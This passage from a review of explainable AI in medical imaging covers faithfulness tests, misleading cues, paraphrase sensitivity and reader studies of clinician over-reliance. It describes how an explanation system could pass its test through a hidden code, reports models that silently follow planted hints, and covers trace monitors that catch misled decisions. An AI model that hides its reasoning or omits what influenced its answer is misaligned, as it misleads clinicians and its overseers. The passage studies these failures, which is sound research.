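The average is needed because one X-ray can have several diagnoses, and its features aren't separated by disease. The prediction loss is high if the classifier's prediction for diagnosis d from G(e_d) differs from its original prediction. The target is the classifier's original prediction, even if it was wrong, so WeNLEX can learn to explain mistakes.

The plausibility loss keeps the text close to what clinicians write. It compares generated sentences e with real sentences r for the same diagnosis:

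L_plausible = average k(e, e′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 · average k(e, r)

Here k is close to 1 for two similar sentences and close to 0 for two very different ones. The loss is zero when the generated and real sentences have the same distribution, so the generated sentences have to resemble the real ones as a group, but no sentence has to match a particular example. The weight given to each loss is also learned during training.

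Five real sentences per diagnosis were enough, or 35 across the seven diagnoses, compared with 35,600 in the full training set. Using 10 or 20 per diagnosis brought no clear improvement. However, WeNLEX's encoder and decoder had already been trained on much more radiology text, from other chest X-ray reports.

Training the classifier jointly with WeNLEX raised its AUC by 2.21 percentage points, but Rio-Torto and colleagues don't report how much the AUC varied between runs.

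#### The faithfulness results

To test the explanations, the team used CheXagent, another chest X-ray model, to mark the area each sentence referred to so that the software could hide that area. CheXagent also guessed the diagnosis in place of a human reader. The third score, a version of CLEV with a maximum of 100, compared the evidence in the sentence with the classifier's own predictions instead of with a radiologist's sentence.

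| Version | Predictions changed by hiding the cited area | Diagnosis guessed from the text alone | CLEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, one human sentence per diagnosis, joint training | 97.6% | 90.0% | 10.4 |
| WeNLEX, plausibility loss only, frozen classifier | 92.0% | 86.9% | 7.6 |
| WeNLEX, all three losses, frozen classifier | 91.5% | 90.5% | 9.4 |
| WeNLEX, all three losses, joint training | 95.7% | 91.2% | 10.6 |

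Rio-Torto and colleagues conclude that the explanations are faithful, but the table only weakly supports this. Adding the two losses meant to ensure faithfulness barely changed the result of hiding the cited area. The earlier system had the highest figure, even though it learned by imitating human sentences and should therefore be the least faithful.

Both jointly trained systems scored higher than the frozen ones. Joint training may make explanations more faithful, or it may produce classifiers that are easier to disturb. Covering an equal area elsewhere would help distinguish these possibilities, but the team reports no such control.

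Another experiment suggests that the test hardly depends on the sentence's content. The team had GPT-4o rewrite the example sentences for people without medical training, then trained a new version of WeNLEX on them. CheXagent could now guess the diagnosis from only 64.4% of the explanations, but hiding the area cited in the explanation still changed 91.4% of the predictions. Rio-Torto and colleagues suggest that the new sentences still described the location clearly. If so, a sentence that names the right place can pass even if it names the wrong finding.

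One problem with the guessing test is that the text can give away the answer. With all three losses and a frozen classifier, CheXagent was right 82.5% of the time from the image, 88.8% from the image and the text, and 90.5% from the text alone. It did best without the image, which suggests that it often just found the diagnosis in the text.

CLEV comes closest to measuring whether the text reports the classifier's own evidence, and the best score is 10.6. High scores are hard to reach because rare findings count as much as common ones, but this score still suggests that the text often omits the evidence the classifier predicted.

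#### Could a code pass the test?

WeNLEX could pass its own training test by using a code, because the image generator receives the 768 numbers rather than the words, and it is trained together with the parts that produce those numbers.

Suppose the decoder writes "left basilar opacity concerning for pneumonia" for two X-rays, although one of the 768 numbers is 0.50 for the first and 0.52 for the second. The generator could learn to draw an opacity for 0.50 and a metal token for 0.52. Both generated images would then reproduce the classifier's features and prediction, but a doctor would see the same sentence both times. The images wouldn't have to look like X-rays, since the losses measure only how the classifier responds to them. The plausibility loss makes hidden codes like this harder to form but doesn't rule them out.

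A developer could check for a code by decoding the numbers into words, encoding those words again and generating an image from the result. If the features no longer match, the words didn't carry the information. Replacing the sentence with a paraphrase would then reveal a code hidden in the choice of words. Changing "left" to "right" should also move the finding. Rio-Torto and colleagues don't report these checks.

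Even a text without a code could pass the test for the wrong reason. The feature loss uses an early classifier layer with 401,408 values, many of which may not affect the final prediction. It therefore rewards a good description of the X-ray, whether or not the classifier used what the text describes. A text could achieve a low prediction loss just by naming the disease.

### Plant a misleading cue

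A tester who plants a cue in the question knows part of the right explanation in advance. Suppose a model correctly finds no pneumonia in 100 X-rays. The tester asks again, adding "a colleague thinks this is pneumonia" to each question, and checks the answer and the explanation. The tester then repeats the test, instructing the model to mention any outside influence.

| Outcome | Ordinary instructions | Told to mention influences |
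|---|---|---|
| Changes to pneumonia, mentions the colleague | 12 | 70 |
| Changes to pneumonia, doesn't mention the colleague | 48 | 5 |
| Keeps its answer, mentions the colleague | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps its answer, doesn't mention the colleague | 30 | 15 |

Under ordinary instructions, the model follows the cue 60 times and fails to mention it in 48 of those explanations. If one of the 48 cites an opacity, that explanation is incomplete, because the same X-ray got the opposite answer without the colleague's opinion. The 30 cases in the last row aren't evidence of unfaithfulness, since an explanation needn't mention a cue that had no effect. A careful tester would also repeat the questions without the cue to see how many answers change by chance.

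The new instruction cuts the silent errors from 48 to 5, but the model now follows the cue 75 times, so its diagnoses are worse even though its explanations are more open. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a non-medical experiment. One model named the colours of shapes in 50 images that contained marks pointing to a wrong answer. It followed the marks 44 times, 40 of them silently. When a written hint also pointed to the same wrong answer, the model made 49 errors, but only 6 were silent. In 35 of the 49, the explanation mentioned the hint but not the marks, so counting any mention as openness would have hidden the omission.

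*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that many explanations that omit a cue contain correct reasoning towards the right answer but end with the wrong one. An attentive reader could notice that contradiction, so these explanations are easier to catch and less dangerous than a coherent argument for the wrong answer.

#### Medical reasoning models

Afolabi and colleagues added a hint naming a wrong option to their exam questions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time but still followed it in 80% of cases.

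In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran a much larger test with 8,627 questions. They compared a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option with a bare assertion that the option was correct. They then checked whether the visible answers to 1,153 of the questions mentioned the cue.

| Model | Chose the wrong option: made-up claim | Chose the wrong option: bare assertion | Didn't mention the claim | Didn't mention the assertion |
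|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often than the made-up claim did, and they mentioned it less often. When an answer didn't mention the assertion, the model had still followed it 61% to 88% of the time, compared with at most 15% for an unmentioned made-up claim. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 points, compared with only 4 points for one attributed to the patient.

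The reasoning trace, which a model writes before its visible answer, was more informative. Between 81% and 98% of traces mentioned the cue. A second model that read the traces of an open model caught 78% of the misled decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It caught at most 32% when it read only the visible answers. The leading commercial providers withhold the full trace, which is a problem for hospitals that use their models.

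The text of a trace can also carry a cue's influence to the answer without mentioning the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which R1-14B had followed a cue without mentioning it, cut them off at various points, and had the model continue from each fragment with the cue removed. When the cue was the made-up claim, half of the continuations reached the wrong answer once the fragment included about a third of a typical trace. When it was the bare assertion, the fragment had to include almost three quarters.

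These were written questions, so the rates may differ for models that read images.

### Rephrase the question

Rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change a diagnosis. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote several paraphrases of each question, and GPT-5-mini discarded any whose answer could differ from the original's for some X-ray, which left 92,856. On the American X-rays, 3.3% to 36.8% of the paraphrases changed the answer, depending on the model.

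PSF-Med scores only a model's answers, but if rewording a question changes the answer, the model's explanation is incomplete. Suppose a model looks at one X-ray and answers "no" to "Is cardiomegaly present?" because "the heart size is normal", but "yes" to "Big heart?" because "the heart is enlarged". Something in the wording changed the answer, and neither explanation mentions it.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find part of the reason that paraphrasing a question can change MedGemma-4B's answer. One feature responded to formal language, with an activation of 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". When it was active, the model's output shifted towards "no". In 158 cases where a paraphrase had changed the answer, the researchers reversed the change in this feature. This undid 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no" on average and restored the original answer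 in 23 of the cases.

Switching the feature off for every question reduced the rate of changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off random features had no effect. So the formality of the question was part of the true explanation for some of these answers, and a model would not have learned to mention it from radiologists' reports.

A model may give stable answers without using the image. On questions about whether a finding was present, rephrasing changed MedGemma-27B's answers for 9.4% of the questions and MedGemma-4B's for 18.2%. But when a blank image replaced the X-ray, the larger model gave the same answer to 85.0% of the questions, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that models can gain consistency by ignoring the image. That is plausible, but which model appears more consistent depends on how they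 count. Over all the American questions, counted per paraphrase, the larger model changed its answers more often than the smaller one (10.6% against 6.7%).

### Edit the reasoning

If a model writes its reasoning before its answer, a tester can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position, Not Provenance* with LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, using 1,000 questions about medical scans for each model. GPT-4o-mini changed one detail in the model's reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and stated which answer should follow from the edited text. The researchers then either presented that text as outside evidence or inserted it as if the model had just written it. They report results for questions with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no.

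| How often the answer followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Inserted as the model's own words | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Own words, edits to whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Own words, edits to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

LLaVA-Med's reasoning seems mostly irrelevant to its answers by one method and mostly decisive by the other. Inserting the text as the model's own words is the better test, because the model's reasoning normally appears in that form. Paraphrases that kept the meaning changed at most 3.3% of the answers in this format, so new wording alone doesn't explain the effect. The poor result for left and right is worrying because confusing them can lead to surgery on the wrong side, but it comes from only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma.

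The figures are high partly because the task was easy. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 10.7 words, and a typical example states that the heart appears enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence already contains the answer, and the model only has to avoid contradicting it.

An answer can also depend on the written reasoning when that reasoning misreports the image. A model might write "the heart is enlarged" because of a metal token in the image and then base its answer on that sentence. Editing the sentence would change the answer, but only erasing the token would show that it led to the sentence. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) tests a model that writes a rationale before marking a finding on a scan. Removing or replacing the rationale substantially changed the marked location, so the model used the text. But the paper acknowledges that the rationales used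 for training may be rationalisations, because they were written with the correct location already known.

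## What happens when clinicians use these explanations

Researchers use reader studies to test whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. In these studies, clinicians diagnose cases with different kinds of help, and the researchers compare their answers with the correct diagnoses.

### What a reader study has to measure

The most important comparison is between clinicians who see a prediction with an explanation and clinicians who see the prediction alone, because it separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 points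 of the six-point gain, and the 0.8 points added with the saliency map could be chance.

A good study also reports accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice, because over-reliance causes harm only when the advice is wrong. It also needs a comparison group, since a doctor can make the same mistake as the model without having seen its output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared physicians who saw the AI's suggestions with a group for whom the system generated suggestions but never displayed them. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), and physicians who didn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and most of the apparent over-reliance in the first group may have been ordinary error.

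The time clinicians take and how confident they are are also worth recording. Reading an explanation takes seconds on every case, including easy ones. Confidence should rise more for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones, because a doctor who becomes surer of everything is less likely to ask for a second opinion when it's needed.

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 X-rays. One group of radiologists sees only its predictions, and another group also sees explanations.

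| Radiologists' correct diagnoses | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is right (80 X-rays) | 68 (85%) | 76 (95%) |
| When the model is wrong (20 X-rays) | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
| All 100 X-rays | 80% | 84% |

The explanations raise average accuracy by four points, but the radiologists now correct only 8 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12. Whether the average rises depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of correct predictions, g the gain in accuracy when the model is right and h the loss when it is wrong. The average changes by

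p · g − (1 − p) · h

which is positive only if p > h / (g + h). In the example, that is 0.20 / (0.10 + 0.20), or about 0.67. If the same model were right about only 60 of 100 X-rays at another hospital, and the radiologists responded to it in the same way, the explanations would lower average accuracy from 75% to 73%.

Clinicians often follow wrong advice even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. One hope is that explanations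 would help readers notice such errors.

### Sentences and heat maps on chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested the kind of explanation that networks learn to write from MIMIC-NLE. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions presented in random order: the prediction alone, or the prediction with a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. Participants believed that each condition used a different AI model, but the same classifier made all the predictions. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of its predictions were right.

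Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, from 1 to 7. An explanation can be rated highly even when the prediction is wrong. For example, a model might accurately describe an opacity but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia.

Across all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. When the prediction was wrong, however, participants who had only the sentence were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a saliency map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The difference from seeing the prediction alone was clearest for wrong predictions with highly rated explanations, where participants who had read a sentence were 10.1% more likely to agree with the model. In one published case, the model wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung), and its highly rated explanations misled participants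 into agreeing.

More accurate sentences wouldn't by themselves prevent over-reliance, because a true description of the X-ray makes a wrong diagnosis more believable. Explanations helped participants when good ones came with right predictions and poor ones came with wrong predictions. In those cases, the sentence and the saliency map together gave an accuracy 7.1 points higher than the sentence alone and 4.5 points higher than the map alone. (The paper reports the gain over the prediction alone as 6.3 points in one place and 4.3 in another.) But a doctor with a real patient can't tell whether they are in one of those cases without already knowing whether the prediction is right.

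The saliency map may have helped because a map that marks an irrelevant area contradicts a confident sentence. In an exploratory analysis, poor maps helped participants notice wrong predictions.

| Condition | Average time per X-ray | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 36.0 seconds | 2.98 |
| Saliency map | 39.6 seconds | 3.11 |
| Sentence | 42.8 seconds | 1.85 |
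| Both | 43.1 seconds | 2.05 |

Participants liked the sentences best, even though sentences alone led to the worst results when the model's prediction was wrong. They also judged the model with saliency maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with sentences, although the two were equally accurate. Spinks and Moens had found a similar preference for text among their three clinicians. Surveys of which explanations doctors prefer are therefore poor evidence of which ones help them.

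Kayser and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and used a realistic model, which makes this one of the better studies of written explanations. But they made many comparisons, several of them significant only at the 5% level, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure. Specialist radiologists might respond differently.

### A comparison: heat maps from a biased model

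Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested only saliency maps in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, so their trial serves as a comparison for the newer kinds of explanation. The comparison is useful because the researchers built the faults into the model themselves and knew what a good explanation should reveal.

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They judged two cases without AI and another six with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps with the predictions.

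| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true benefit could be zero. Even a benefit at the upper end would leave a substantial part of the harm.

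*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. The explanation maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so they seem to have roughly reflected the model's actual bias. Using those features to diagnose pneumonia is medically absurd, but the maps still didn't lead clinicians to discount the prediction.

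Jabbour commented that the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating. A highlighted patch over the ribs doesn't show that the model is relying on age, and a busy doctor may not work that out. A unit named "low bone density", or a sentence that cited the patient's age, would probably be harder to overlook. The trial didn't test this, and the results for sentence explanations of chest X-rays are a reason not to assume it.

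### Naming the signs of melanoma

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues gave clinicians explanations in their own vocabulary. Fourteen dermatologists marked signs from a fixed list, such as "grey patterns" or "white lines", on 3,611 skin images. A network learned to detect these signs, and the system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma signs. For each lesion, it lists the signs in words and outlines them on the image.

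The detected signs decide the diagnosis, so the explanation is tied to it much more closely than one written afterwards would be. The network could still use a shortcut to detect a sign. The design didn't reduce accuracy, as the system's balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary classifier.

The 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases: without AI, then with the system's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and its explanation.

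| | No AI | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the system's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Compared with showing only the diagnosis, adding the explanation raised accuracy by less than one point, which wasn't significant, but it raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the system by 17.52%. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from practice, since the study's phases always came in the same order.

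Agreement with wrong diagnoses increased by 4.8 points (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). This doesn't establish over-reliance, though a substantial amount remains possible.

Chanda and colleagues regard the extra trust as a benefit because it should make doctors more willing to adopt such systems. The system was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, so following it more often could raise their average accuracy, even if they also followed more of its errors. But their trust was not well matched to the evidence. Clinicians gave almost the same trust score when the system displayed high certainty in its diagnosis (6.95 out of 10) as when it displayed low certainty (6.96). For melanoma diagnoses, they trusted the system more when it cited the signs they had chosen themselves, with a correlation of 0.23. Such agreement is reassuring, but the clinician and the system can both be wrong for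 the same reason.

Clinicians with more dermatoscope experience tended to gain more from the explanations. A group who rarely used one had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone and the largest drop when the explanation was added. A technical explanation may be of little use to someone who can't check for the signs it describes.

A follow-up with eye tracking had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was a significant 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI gave explanations than when it did not. They also looked at more places in the image when they disagreed with the system or the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. The two studies are compatible with explanations having a small real benefit, at least for specialists.

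### Reasons written by language models

The newest trials use general language models that write several sentences or paragraphs of reasoning. In the largest, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and a CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

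A control group worked without AI. The other three groups received output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a standard answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
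|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

(The ranges in the last column cover wrong diagnoses with correct and with incorrect explanations. No step-by-step argument combined a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis.)

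Radiologists did best with the step-by-step argument, scoring 7.2 points higher than with the standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this very well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step argument as with the standard answer. The large difference was with the list of five, which may have made readers feel that the right diagnosis had to be among the options.

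A simpler reason for the gain is that GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy was 80% rather than 75%, a difference of one case in 20. If radiologists follow correct advice about 90% of the time, that extra correct answer could by itself add as much as 4.5 percentage points.

The researchers checked this by keeping only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was then 94.0% with the step-by-step argument, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the standard answer and 77.6% in the control group, and the step-by-step argument no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this check discards the cases where the formats differed most. In a separate analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step argument still performed better.

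The trial is good evidence that the format of AI output matters, but weaker evidence that reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. The step-by-step version was wrong in only four cases, very few for studying over-reliance. The standard answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so the group that saw them wasn't quite a prediction-only group.

#### Better arguments for wrong answers

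Song and colleagues studied how persuasive the reasoning was. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026), ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases with suggestions from one of two setups. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when working from radiologists' written descriptions, while GPT-4o, working from the images, was right in 27%.

Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise a 30% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion to about 42%. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura as a synovial sarcoma and described the CT findings in detail. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

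Expertise reduced the odds of accepting wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). Similarly, in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience reduced the effect of bad advice but didn't remove it. However, the quality scores were for whatever the models happened to write, so the cases that led to a persuasive argument for the wrong diagnosis may also be cases that people find hard.

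#### Citations

Some systems cite medical literature to support their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested one called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. In their trial, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

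Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also allow a breakdown by whether CORA was right.

| | Decisions | Correct before seeing CORA | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

Real decisions followed the same pattern as the worked example. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the gains far outweighed the losses, but when it was wrong, physicians did considerably worse than they would have alone.

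The citations seem to have influenced whether physicians changed their answers. When physicians started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases if they judged that at least one source supported it, and in 34.0% if they judged that none did. When they started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw some.

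Checking the sources was a sensible strategy, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting source and 65.8% of the others. It failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. But Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations at random. Physicians already inclined to accept an answer may be more likely to see support for it, which would produce similar figures. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the trial can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the whole system. The questions were also text only, and doctors may be more or less easily persuaded when they are reading an image.

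### Unit names and redrawn images

None of these trials tested network dissection or disentangled factors. The experts who named units in mammography networks or described what had changed in redrawn images were interpreting the model, not using it to diagnose patients.

The closest evidence is a study in the systematic review that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images led to better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than the other two, which mark important regions. But the participants weren't medical experts, and trust and satisfaction proved misleading in the studies of sentences and melanoma signs. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

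A trial of unit names wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could show radiologists mammograms, including many that the network misclassified, like the benign mass in the DeepMiner study. The radiologists would see either the network's prediction alone or the prediction with the unit names. If the names are useful, radiologists who see them should overrule more of the network's errors without rejecting more of its correct predictions.

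### Explanation or validation

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that thorough validation could address doubts about a model's reliability without the problems that explanations introduce. Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. A reader given an explanation of a single case usually has to work out why the highlighted evidence mattered. Chanda and colleagues discuss the argument in their melanoma study and call this problem the interpretability gap. A dermatologist who sees a highlighted corner of a lesion will look for a sign of melanoma there and, if they find one, assume that the model used it.

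The trials mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues. Clinicians who saw heat maps from the biased model didn't recover from its errors, whereas comparing its predictions for patients under and over 80 would have exposed the problem before anyone used it. Similarly, Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia network on X-rays from Indiana and found that it performed worse there.

One reply is that validation gives an error rate but can't identify the errors. If a model is right for 90 of 100 patients, the doctor still has to decide whether a given patient is one of the other ten. Chanda and colleagues accept the need for validation but argue that doctors also need grounds for trusting a particular diagnosis, and that explanations can provide these grounds if they name and locate recognised signs. This aim is reasonable, but their trial doesn't show that they achieved it, because trust rose much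 more than accuracy did.

Another response is to build models whose reasoning is open from the start. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* finds a strong case for preferring such a model when it performs as well as an opaque one, but considers explanations added afterwards still necessary for auditing the opaque models that hospitals already use. The case for explanations is much stronger in auditing. Validation can miss a shortcut that also works on the test patients, and an explanation can suggest which patients or image changes to test next, as with DeGrave and colleagues' colour test of skin cancer classifiers. Developers have time for this follow-up, but doctors in a clinic usually don't.

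The same review recommends adding uncertainty estimates so that software can send doubtful cases to an expert. Automatic referral seems more promising than showing the estimate on screen, because clinicians in the melanoma trial trusted uncertain diagnoses as much as certain ones.

Validation should also include trials of clinicians working with the model, with enough wrong predictions to measure over-reliance, because a model that performs well on its own can still mislead the people who use it. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) tested a melanoma classifier on patients at several German centres and found that it performed better than dermatologists. It didn't examine explanations or whether the classifier would change the dermatologists' decisions.

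### What regulators require

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires an imaging product to explain each prediction in technical terms, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that users can interpret the output and use it properly, and must supply instructions that cover logging, human oversight, performance and limitations. These duties don't apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, imposes transparency duties on some automated decisions but doesn't create a general right to a technical explanation,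 although Chanda and colleagues write that it requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable by users. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees such software whether or not it explains its output. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles under which makers should communicate a product's intended use, performance, limitations and data and, where appropriate, how the model works.
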